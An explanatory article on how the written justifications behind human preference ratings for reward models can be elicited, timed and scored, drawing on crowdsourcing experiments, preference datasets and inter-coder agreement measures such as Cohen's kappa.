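# Improving the written justifications behind human preference ratings for reward models

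## Preference ratings, reward models and the reasons raters write

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses, giving higher scores to those that people are more likely to prefer. Developers train it on preference ratings. To produce a rating, a rater, usually a paid worker, reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one, often marking how strong the preference is ("slightly better", "much better"). Many projects also ask the rater to write a justification, a sentence or two explaining the choice.

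Developers then use the scores to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method of the same name (RLHF), describes the basic process in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They next collect preference ratings on pairs of responses and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model produces many new responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. No rater looks at the responses in this last step, so if the reward model has learned the wrong lesson from the ratings, the language model will learn it too.

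Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

### From a choice to a training signal

The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, r. The training data contain no correct value of r for any response. They contain only the raters' choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other as

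P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the model assigns the rater's choice a probability of σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. A gap of zero gives a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 3 gives only 0.05. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the probability, so it is nearly three times as large for a pair in the wrong order by one point (0.73) as for a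 pair in the right order by one point (0.27).

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. The rater's choice is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, merely better than the alternative. When both responses are wrong, the less wrong one still enters the data as "chosen".

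Projects that record how strongly raters prefer a response can also use this in training. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether raters had found the winner slightly better, better or much better. A reward model trained this way from scratch scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, compared with 91.5 for one trained with the unweighted loss. Preference strength can determine how much a pair counts in training, but it doesn't show why raters preferred the winner.

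### What the label leaves out

An invented example shows the gap. The prompt is "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?"

Response 1 is correct and terse: "Air pressure is lower there, so water boils below 100 °C and the pasta cooks in cooler water."

Response 2 is fluent but contains a factual error: "Mountain cooking surprises a lot of people! Thin air raises the boiling point of water, so your pot needs longer to get hot enough. Keep the lid on, add two or three minutes to the time on the packet, and taste as you go."

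The most natural explanation for a rater choosing Response 1 is that the rater caught the mistake about the boiling point, but Response 1 is also shorter, has no exclamation mark and offers no cooking advice. A reward model that scored responses by brevity alone would fit this pair perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of the response the rater used, and warns that the data do not determine the score beyond the cases they cover. More pairs help only as far as they separate these features, as a pair does when its correct answer is the longer one. If correct answers in a dataset tend to be short, the labels cannot show whether raters were rewarding correctness or brevity. Lambert lists several preferences that enter rating data in this way, including preferences for length, certain formatting,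 flattery and responses that open well.

Rating instructions can give one label two meanings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues told raters to mark a response "much better" if it was correct and the other was not, and to prefer the shorter response if the two seemed otherwise tied. Suppose Response 1 is correct and shorter, and Response 2 contains an error. A careful rater would mark Response 1 as much better, while a rater who missed the error and thought the two about equal might mark it as slightly better because it is shorter. A project that keeps only the direction of the choice would record the two ratings as identical.

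Researchers can try to recover the missing information afterwards. For groups of similar examples in a preference dataset, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures which features of the responses the labels select for or against, and keeps only the effects that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data. A person can then check whether a preference for caution, for example, appears only where caution is sensible or runs through the whole dataset by accident. This method produces hypotheses about the dataset, but it can't show why a particular rater rejected Response 2, and the obvious way to find that out is to ask the rater.

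Asking raters for justifications does not by itself change the reward model, because the loss above has no term for them. For a given choice, the standard reward model receives the same update whether the rater wrote nothing or a careful paragraph. Better justifications can improve it only indirectly, if having to write makes raters choose more carefully, or if the people running the project read the text and correct or discard bad ratings. Developers can also train on the text itself with a generative reward model, which writes an analysis of the responses before it gives a verdict.

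### Specific, justified and faithful

The same choice between the two pasta answers could reach a project in any of these forms:

| What the rater submits | Specific? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 preferred (the bare label) | no | no |
| "Response 1 is more helpful." | no | no |
| "Response 2 states that thin air raises the boiling point of water." | yes | no |
| "Response 1 is much better. Response 2 states that thin air raises the boiling point of water. Thin air lowers it, so the reader would learn the opposite of the real cause." | yes | yes |

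A justification is specific if it names a feature or passage of a response. A reader can find the sentence about the boiling point and check it, but "more helpful" doesn't point to any part of Response 1. A comment is justified if it explains why the feature it names makes the response better or worse. The comment in the third row names a passage but doesn't say that the claim is false or that this matters. A justification (the text) can therefore fail to be justified (the quality), and many do.

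Both terms come from research on feedback to people. Ngoon, Fraser and colleagues (2018) built CritiqueKit, a system that helps reviewers of creative work give feedback that is "specific, actionable, and justified". Actionable feedback suggests a change, such as "add a sentence on air pressure" or "correct the boiling point". This helps students because they need to revise their design or essay. In preference rating, Response 2 is a fixed piece of text in a training set, and the pipeline needs a record of how it compares with Response 1 and on what grounds. Advice on how to repair it adds little, except in projects that also train a model to rewrite responses using criticism.

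Justifications used as training data need a different third quality, faithfulness. A justification is faithful if it states the reason for the rater's choice, rather than a reason the rater found afterwards. For example, a rater might pick Response 1 because they dislike the chatty tone of Response 2. When asked for a justification, the rater rereads Response 2, notices the mistake and submits the last row of the table. That justification is true, specific and justified, but it is not faithful, and nobody could tell this from the text. It still works as a lesson about pasta and boiling points, but it is misleading as evidence of what the labels in the dataset reward, because this rater would have chosen Response 1 even if Response 2 had been correct.

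People sometimes give reasons for choices they never made. In a choice-blindness experiment, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the option that the person turned down, and then ask for an explanation. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies this test to preference rating, with 50 participants from the online platform Prolific and 200 swapped trials, and finds that some raters accept the swapped response as their own choice and justify it. In other, more reassuring cases, participants reported no swap but wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, so the text kept some trace of their real grounds. The experiment shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice. It does not show how often ordinary justifications are unfaithful, since real projects do not swap their raters' choices.

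Raters' behavior can also provide evidence about what caused a rating. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) supplements the usual labels with records of how raters read, including estimates of which words they focused on. In one example, a rater comparing two answers about flavorings for beef patties focuses on a strange remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, which appears in the response the rater later chooses. The gaze data cannot show whether the remark amused the rater or was merely puzzling, so they work better as a check on a written reason than as a replacement for one.

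### From bare choices to written reasons

Early preference datasets recorded little beyond which response the rater preferred. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains more than 160,000 pairs of responses with the preferred one marked. Its raters scored the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes, but, as Lambert recounts, the developers reduced the scale to a binary signal before training. Written reasons became available on a large scale in 2023 with UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters and included two or three sentences of reasoning with every rating.

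Human-written reasons followed in October 2024 with NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang and colleagues believed it was the first open dataset of human-written justifications to cover general topics. They gave raters little guidance on what to write, and the results were uneven. Most justifications included a sentence announcing the winner, but only about half of those sentences contained the word "because". This is only a rough measure of how many raters gave reasons, since they usually wrote several more sentences and could give a reason without using "because" (as in the last row of the table above). Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected over 40,000 rated pairs from more than 6,400 raters and required justifications of 10 to 50 words with no vague statements.

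Machines have taken over much of the work that raters used to do. In mathematics and much of programming, developers can train a model against automatic checks of the answer, without preference ratings. For other tasks, a language model can often act as the rater at far lower cost. Human ratings are still used where no automatic check exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, because no program can verify its pace, plot and creativity. In 2025 they observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to rate and annotate data.

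The September 2026 version of Lambert's book describes a similar division of labor. Models now write most of the example answers used in instruction training, but the choice between human and model preference ratings is less settled. Academic studies find that model ratings perform about as well as human ones, while the leading companies still treat human ratings as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model ratings are consistent but systematically biased. Some developers, including NVIDIA, mix the two. The leading companies have not published the proportion they use, or most of the instructions they give their raters. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all of its human preference data along with their collection methods.

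## Deciding whether to ask for a reason, and when in the task

Requiring justifications takes raters' time and may change their ratings. Having to give a reason might make raters read both responses properly, but it might also push them toward whichever difference is easiest to put into words. Researchers have measured the first of these effects mainly on tasks with a right answer, where the results are encouraging.

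### What a required excerpt does to accuracy

The clearest evidence comes from web search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge how relevant 700 web pages were to particular searches. In the standard version, workers only rated each page on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In another, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. The researchers collected five judgments per page in each version and scored them against trusted judgments from TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search engines. They ignored the excerpts when scoring, so the gains below came from asking for excerpts rather than from using them.

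| | Rating only | Rating plus excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of one worker (three levels of relevance) | 47% | 64% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined (relevant or not) | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers beyond chance (1 = perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per task, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

Both versions paid five cents per judgment. Three judgments per page with excerpts came close to 90% accuracy for 15 cents, while five without excerpts reached 86% for 25 cents.

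The time figures need more caution because they cover only workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. These workers were 8% of the workforce, although they did about half the work. Beginners were much slower, and their times fell more gradually when they had to find an excerpt. In an earlier project, trusted annotators marked the telling words in movie reviews, which doubled the time per review.

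In a longer account of the search experiment, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) tested whether the excerpt version had better results because it attracted more practiced workers. They split the 43% of the data they still had by workers' experience. With the excerpt version, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, so experience can't explain the difference. They could not rule out a subtler kind of selection, in which some people avoided or abandoned the version that looked like more work because both paid the same.

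Part of the gain probably came from discouraging careless clicking. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes at least as much effort as doing the task honestly, and that workers may also worry about being caught. Consistent with this, giving reliable workers more weight raised the combined accuracy of bare ratings from 84% to 86% but did not improve the accuracy of ratings with excerpts, perhaps because the excerpts had already kept out careless work. The experiment accepted anyone, with no screening or test questions. A company that trains and monitors its raters has less carelessness to remove and should expect a gain smaller than 15 points.

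In preference rating, a rater could do the equivalent of giving an excerpt by highlighting the sentence about the boiling point in the second pasta answer. Highlighting is quick and easy for a program to verify, but it fails when the problem is something missing. A rater who rejects a response for leaving out a safety warning has nothing to highlight and needs to be able to write a sentence instead. Workers who judged a page irrelevant had the same difficulty, because no passage can prove that the rest of a page is useless, and some entered "N/A".

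### Reasons in the rater's own words

The evidence that asking for a reason helps is weaker for free text than for excerpts. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether sentences chosen for their difficulty implied that a person had lived in a certain place. The official guidelines were counterintuitive: working in a city did not count as living there, but holding national office in a country did. One group of 51 workers only answered, while another group of 116 answered, explained their answer in a text box, and then saw an opposing argument and could change their answer. The second group was more accurate even on its first answers, at 66% compared with 59%.

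These workers gave their first answer to each question before writing a reason for it, so writing the reason cannot have improved that answer. Knowing they would have to explain themselves may have made them more careful, or explaining earlier answers may have taught them something about the guidelines. Drapeau and colleagues also could not rule out that the longer task had retained a different kind of worker.

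*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) reports a less encouraging result from image labeling. According to Kutlu and colleagues, asking workers for justifications without using the text any further did not make the labels more accurate. Kutlu and colleagues point out that free text is harder to check than an excerpt. Timing may also matter, since workers in *Revolt* explained their labels only after they had submitted them and others had disagreed.

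Free-text reasons can still be worth paying for if other people read them. In MicroTalk, workers took a median of 25 minutes to finish twenty sentences with the arguments and 15 minutes without. For the same money, the full process reached 84% accuracy, compared with 64% for the best way of combining simple votes. That advantage depended on keeping only workers who had written relatively complex reasons on practice questions. Simple voting stopped improving after three or four workers because the majority was wrong about many of these sentences, and extra votes repeated the mistake. A preference project faces the same problem when most raters miss a subtle factual error. More ratings won't correct it, but one rater's written reason might alert a reviewer.

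### Ratings without a settled preference

Unlike all of these tasks, many preference ratings have no answer key, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings do not record a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind.

They looked for the same behavior in two public datasets where one person had scored very similar material more than once, on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains scores for chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, this happened in 240 of 673 pairs. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave the maximum harm score to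 a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request in different words.

This inconsistency affected the overall verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. The verdict therefore often depends on which raters a project keeps, but the filtered verdict isn't necessarily better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, even without thinking hard about any of it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also accept that many ratings probably rest on stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other.

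Their checks rely on repeated ratings, so they do not test whether requiring a reason would reveal that a rating has no real judgment behind it or only make it look justified. Which of these happens probably depends on what went wrong with the rating.

If the rater has no preference, as with two equally bland greetings, requiring a reason is likely to make things worse. If the form also requires a winner and at least ten words with no vague statements, as the HelpSteer3 rules did, the rater has little choice but to make something up. The choice-blindness experiment showed that some people can justify choices they never made. The form needs an alternative to giving a reason, such as a "no real difference" option. In the search experiment, workers could type a fixed sentence when the text of the page had not helped them decide, and they did so in about 10% of cases.

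Preferences that a rater forms on the spot are harder to detect. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and then at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. The rater might have justified the first score by calling the answer balanced and the second by calling it evasive. Both justifications would have been faithful, and neither would have looked suspicious alone. A project can detect this instability only by giving the rater the same item again, but the two justifications would then help explain what had changed.

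Carelessness is easier to detect. When a chatbot only repeated the user's prompt, one rater scored the response 47 once and 1 another time. A rater would find it hard to write anything specific in favor of that response without noticing that it only repeated the prompt.

Written reasons are most useful when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Having them rate the same items again won't reveal this difference, but their written reasons should make it obvious.

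Even a poor reason can help a second reader. One worker in the search experiment marked a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, then pasted in an excerpt about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer saw the contradiction and corrected the rating. Across the experiment, reviewers who saw the page, the rating and the excerpt fixed 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones. McDonnell and colleagues had no group that reviewed ratings without excerpts, so it isn't clear how much the excerpts helped beyond having a second person look.

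### Before or after the choice

In the simplest arrangement, the rater chooses and then explains. The writing can't influence the initial choice, so the rating stays close to a first reaction, though raters may choose more carefully if they know they must explain. This order also encourages raters to defend their choice with reasons they found afterwards. Some raters will notice while writing that they can't support their choice, and will change it if the form allows. A project that saves both the first and final choices can count how often they differ and decide later which to train on.

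Writing the reason first forces the rater to examine the responses before committing to one. Neither McDonnell and colleagues nor Drapeau and colleagues compared the two orders, so the case for either order rests on argument. If people build many of their preferences from whatever is on their mind at the time, writing a reason will change the preference by changing what they are thinking about. This should help with the two pasta answers. The false claim about the boiling point is the most important difference and is easy to describe, so a rater who has to write something specific is likely to find it.

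The better of two short stories may win because of its voice or timing, which many people can feel but few can describe. A rater who has to write a reason before choosing may settle on a spelling mistake or the length of a paragraph and then choose on that basis. The accuracy gains in web search are little evidence that writing first helps here. Higher agreement wouldn't show that it helps either, because raters could agree more just by relying on the same superficial features. A project could test for the problem by randomly assigning whether raters write or choose first on a few hundred creative items, then comparing how often the longer or more heavily formatted response wins under each order.

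Writing the reason before choosing a rating doesn't guarantee that the reason is faithful either. A rater can come to prefer one response within seconds and then write notes that favor it.

### Criteria written before the responses are judged

Raters who write down what a good answer needs before seeing any answers have not yet made a choice that they might try to defend. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, used a version of this approach to build a benchmark for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators first wrote several criteria for each prompt. Three annotators then independently compared the two responses under a given criterion and either marked one as better or called a tie.

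The method was wasteful. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of instances because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. That left either 62% or about 65%, depending on whether the 15% refers to the original total or to what remained after the first cut. The annotators were three computer science PhD students with detailed guidelines, and a large team of ordinary raters might well lose more. But a project can avoid some of the wasted work by checking the criteria before anyone compares responses under them.

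Jin and colleagues describe the criteria as based on the prompt, but they had already collected the responses by that stage. To get the full protection against after-the-fact reasons, a project should hide the responses until the rater has submitted the criteria.

This order also changes what the rating means. The first pasta answer wins under the criterion "explains the cause correctly", while the second wins under "gives practical cooking advice". Both labels are right, but a developer can't tell from either one which response is better overall. Omni-Reward handles this by storing the criterion with the label and having the reward model predict the winner from both responses and the criterion. A project that trains an ordinary reward model needs a single overall choice, so someone must still decide how much each criterion matters.

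Raters also can't anticipate every fault. Nobody planning a comparison of beef patty flavorings would list "should not describe mayonnaise as a weapon" as a criterion. Raters therefore need a place to add what the criteria missed, and the project should mark these as later additions, because raters may have thought of them only after forming a preference.

### Reasons supplied by a model

Having a language model draft the reason for the rater to approve could save time, but an experiment on commonsense questions suggests that it could also change the ratings themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took a correct and a wrong answer to each of 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer. People recruited through Prolific then rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after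 reading the argument for, the argument against, or both.

The arguments contained no new evidence. For example, one question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that people in many households share their bedrooms. Arguments like this lowered the average rating of correct answers by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on the other, compared with ratings from other people in an earlier study without arguments. Wrong answers scored about 2.8 with a supporting argument and 1.9 with an opposing one.

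Correct answers lost 0.26 and 0.44 points even when GPT-4o argued for them, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. When people saw both sides, correct answers still lost about 0.7 points from their original ratings.

Rating the plausibility of short answers is a different task from comparing two AI responses, so the effect may differ in size. But MicroTalk found a similar problem with arguments written by people. In an early version, workers who saw arguments for both sides before answering were no more likely to be right. In another test, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to give up correct answers as good arguments persuaded to give up wrong ones. The researchers' own arguments changed workers' answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to be toward the right answer.

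A rater who reads a model's draft justification before choosing may adopt the model's preference, and the project would then pay human rates for a rating that is partly the model's. The rater's approval of the draft would not reveal this, because a rater persuaded by the draft would sincerely agree with it. If a project uses model-written reasons at all, it should show them only after the rater has submitted both a choice and a justification, and store any change as a separate rating.

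## Measuring how specific and well reasoned a justification is

A project that rewrites its instructions or retrains its raters needs a way to tell whether the justifications got better. Asking the same few narrow questions about every justification, and checking that two people working separately give the same answers, is safer than just reading a sample from before and after the change. Longer and smoother text tends to impress readers whether or not the reasons have improved.

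### Five yes-or-no questions

In the scheme below, a coder other than the rater reads the prompt, the two responses and the justification, then answers each question yes or no.

| Question | How to decide |
|---|---|
| Does it name a feature? | Yes if another reader could find the feature in a response, or confirm that it is missing. "Clear" or "detailed" alone gets a no. |
| Does it give a reason? | Yes if it explains why that feature makes the response better or worse. If it names no feature, the answer is no. |
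| Does it compare both responses? | Yes if it describes something in each response. Naming a winner isn't enough. |
| Are its facts correct? | No if it makes any false statement about the responses or the subject. |
| Does it agree with the rating? | Yes if a coder who can't see the rating would pick the same winner from the text. |

The first question needs a firm rule because people can point at a passage without saying anything specific about it. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written peer reviews, defines a comment's specificity by how explicitly it refers to part of a paper and how clearly it identifies the problem there. By that standard, the answer for "the second sentence of Response 2 is bad" should be no, because the comment doesn't identify the problem.

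Some researchers use graded scales instead. On one scale in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), a review comment scores 2 points if it offers some support for its claim but the justification is "vague, insufficient, or not fully articulated". Two coders could easily disagree about which comments fit that description. A yes-or-no question loses some detail, but the project has to write down what counts as a yes.

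For the last question, coders can also check whether the justification matches the strength of the rating. The instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference reserve "slightly better" for pairs that don't differ in correctness. Under that rule, a justification that cites a factual error contradicts a rating of "slightly better", even if it names the right winner.

### Scoring the pasta answers

Suppose five raters all prefer Response 1, the short correct answer about cooking pasta in the mountains. Two coders score the raters' justifications. Where the coders differ, the first coder's score comes first.

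| Rating and justification | Feature | Reason | Comparison | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Better: "Response 1 is better than Response 2 because it is more accurate and helpful." | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| B. Much better: "Response 2 states that thin air raises the boiling point of water. Thin air lowers it, as Response 1 explains, so a reader of Response 2 would learn the opposite of the real cause." | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
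| C. Slightly better: "Response 1 is better. It is one sentence long, while Response 2 has three and opens with an exclamation." | yes | yes / no | yes | yes | yes |
| D. Better: "Response 2 tells the cook to keep the lid on and add two or three minutes, which is what someone at the stove needs." | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| E. Much better: "Response 1 is much better because it explains that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, which is the real cause. Response 2 offers only cooking tips." | yes | yes | yes | no / yes | yes |

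On C, the first coder thought it obvious that a shorter answer is better, while the second wanted the rater to say what was wrong with three sentences. On E, the second coder missed that the rater had got Response 1 backwards. The error is easy to miss because the sentence reads well and the rater picked the right winner.

The coders gave the same answer 23 times out of 25, which is 92% agreement. This figure flatters them, because two people who mostly answer yes will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

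κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement the coders reached, and p_e is the agreement they would reach by chance if each gave out the same number of yeses and nos at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Projects should calculate it separately for each question. For "Does it give a reason?", the steps are:

1. The coders agree on four justifications out of five, so p_o = 0.80.
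2. The first coder says yes to 4/5 and the second to 3/5. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and both would say no with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Adding these gives p_e = 0.56.
3. κ = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.24 / 0.44 = 0.55.

The coders also agree 80% of the time about facts, but the second coder answered yes every time, and the first answered yes 80% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so kappa is 0, meaning the coders agree no more often than expected by chance.

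Five justifications are far too few for a real test. If the second coder had said yes to C, kappa for reasons would have risen from 0.55 to 1. With 200 justifications and the same proportions, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.67.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every answer is the same. Suppose two coders each say no to two justifications out of 100, with no overlap. They agree on 96%, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero. A project should report percent agreement and kappa, along with how often each coder said yes.

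Adding up the five answers would give a misleading total. By the first coder's answers, E would score 4 and A would score 2, although E teaches something false and A is merely empty. D would score 3 even though it argues for the response the rater rejected. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026), by researchers at the video company Kuaishou, scores viewers' reasons for liking or disliking livestreams. A reason that is irrelevant, unsafe, ungrounded or inconsistent with the viewer's stated preference can't pass overall, however coherent or specific it is. A preference project could likewise require correct facts and agreement with the rating, then report the answers to the other three questions as percentages.

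### How much agreement to expect

Raw percentages overstate how much people agree when they classify written comments. In *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026), five people with machine-learning training sorted 470 peer-review comments into assessments of a paper's claims and methods, judgments of its value, and comments that fitted neither. Raw agreement was 88.1%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55. Chance agreement was high because most of the comments were assessments, and the two figures imply it was about 73%.

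Na and Kim also measured whether a judgment of value came with explicit evidence, which is close to the "reason" question. Three language models coded this for comments on 500 papers. The average kappa between models was 0.76 for the type of comment but only 0.33 for the presence of evidence. Each model's codes were more consistent across repeated runs than with the other models' codes, which suggests that each model applied its own threshold for what counted as evidence. People didn't code this question, so it is unclear whether they would have done better.

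The Kuaishou researchers report closer agreement among their experts, who differed by an average of 0.15 points when scoring specificity on a four-point scale. Their task was probably easier, because the reasons were short (a median of five Chinese characters in a sample) and the experts had a written description of every score. The average difference also isn't corrected for chance, so it could be small simply because most reasons got the same score.

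Broad judgments of quality are less consistent. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), people evaluating the same review from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS disagreed 28% to 32% of the time. Borrowing another project's instructions may not help. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues got low agreement with an existing guide for rating reviews and had to write their own.

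Discarding disagreements can also produce a high kappa. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw preference ratings and 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and removed pairs where even those three were far apart. This may be a sensible way to clean training data, but the 0.843 doesn't describe how well the raters agreed. A project that measures agreement between its coders should calculate kappa before anyone discusses or discards a disagreement.

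### Words, keywords and model classifications

Coding justifications by hand is slow, so researchers with thousands of them look for features a program can count. HelpSteer2-Preference is the most useful test case because Wang and colleagues analyzed the same human-written justifications in several ways.

They first excluded the 7.6% of justifications that never stated which response was better. Some listed the strengths and weaknesses of each response without choosing, and others called the two equal. The remaining 24,698 averaged about four sentences, and 97.8% mentioned both responses. The word "because" appeared in 53% of them, while alternatives such as "due to" appeared in less than 1%.

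The two figures don't measure how specific or well reasoned a justification is. The raters were instructed to refer to "@Response 1" and "@Response 2", and the stock sentence "@Response 1 is better than @Response 2" mentions both without describing either. Among the five pasta justifications, "because" appears only in A, which has no substance, and E, which is false.

Wang and colleagues then looked at which of five qualities the raters wrote about. They took the 500 most common words in a subset with one justification per pair and picked out by hand those related to each quality, such as "accurate", "wrong" and "missing" for correctness. They also had a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, judge whether each justification discussed each quality.

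| Quality | Justifications with a keyword | Justifications the model counted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

Part of the gap arises because people can write about a quality without using its keywords. B is entirely about correctness but contains none of the 21 correctness keywords, while A contains one and would be counted. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword lists miss a lot, but say that the relative importance of the qualities is similar under both methods. This is only roughly true, because correctness ranks first by keywords and helpfulness by model, and coherence and verbosity also swap places.

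The model's figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. It answered yes for 61.4% of justifications when asked about "correctness or completeness", but for only 16.0% when asked about the truthfulness of the responses. Completeness probably explains much of the difference, since a rater can say that a response left something out without calling it false. The report on the dataset gives no human codes for these questions, so there is no way to tell which method is more accurate.

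The model's prompt also contained only the justification, without the two responses, so the model could detect that a rater had discussed correctness but not whether the rater was right. A model given only the justification would have no basis for rejecting E.

Simple counts are still useful for following trends in a large dataset. Kuznetsov and colleagues averaged three simple measures of a peer review: its length, the number of requests, and the number of explicit references to sections, figures, pages or lines. Across reviews, this average had a correlation of 0.6 with an average of three measures that relied on language models. The closest equivalent in preference rating would be to count the phrases that a justification quotes from a response, but a rater who knows about the count can raise it by pasting in a sentence. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that people could game their overall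 score and every part of it. Keyword matching has the same weakness, whether it runs after the reviewer has finished or during typing, as in CritiqueKit.

A program that looks for good features should also treat praise and criticism separately. At Kuaishou, 24.2% of viewers' reasons for disliking a stream passed the quality check, compared with 6.8% of reasons for liking one, because the positive reasons contained more generic praise. If raters behave the same way, a project could raise its average score just by getting raters to write more about the losing response.

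### Longer justifications look better

Length is the most serious confounder, a factor that can change a score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. Goldberg and colleagues demonstrated this in a randomized trial with 458 evaluators. They padded ten peer reviews with material that added nothing, such as repeated summaries, form headings written out as sentences, and text from the reviewed paper's abstract. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. Each evaluator saw either the original or the padded version of one review.

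The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale of overall quality. They also gained 0.31 points on a five-point scale for whether their claims were "well supported", although the padding added no support. The largest gain, 0.83 points, was for covering all the required aspects. Peer reviews are much longer than most justifications, so the effect on a 40-word justification could be smaller, but the experiment gives good reason to distrust any overall quality score that rises with length.

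A correlation between length and score doesn't by itself prove a bias toward length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six automatic judges graded answers against written criteria, and longer answers to the same question scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. The longer answers tended to cover more of the criteria, and the judges rewarded the coverage. However, two groups of answer sheets that averaged about 230 and 520 characters per answer had almost identical average scores (0.875 and 0.868). Length can reflect real effort in peer review too. The highest-scoring review that Kuznetsov and colleagues found was ten pages long, and the reviewed paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship.

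Adjusting for length statistically is risky because a rater who adds a reason has to write more words, so comparing only justifications of equal length could hide a real improvement. A padding test separates the effect of length from the effect of better reasoning. The project adds empty sentences to a random half of a sample and gives the whole sample to coders who haven't seen the originals. If the padded half gets more yeses, the coders are rewarding length and need stricter rules.

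### Polished justifications and model scorers

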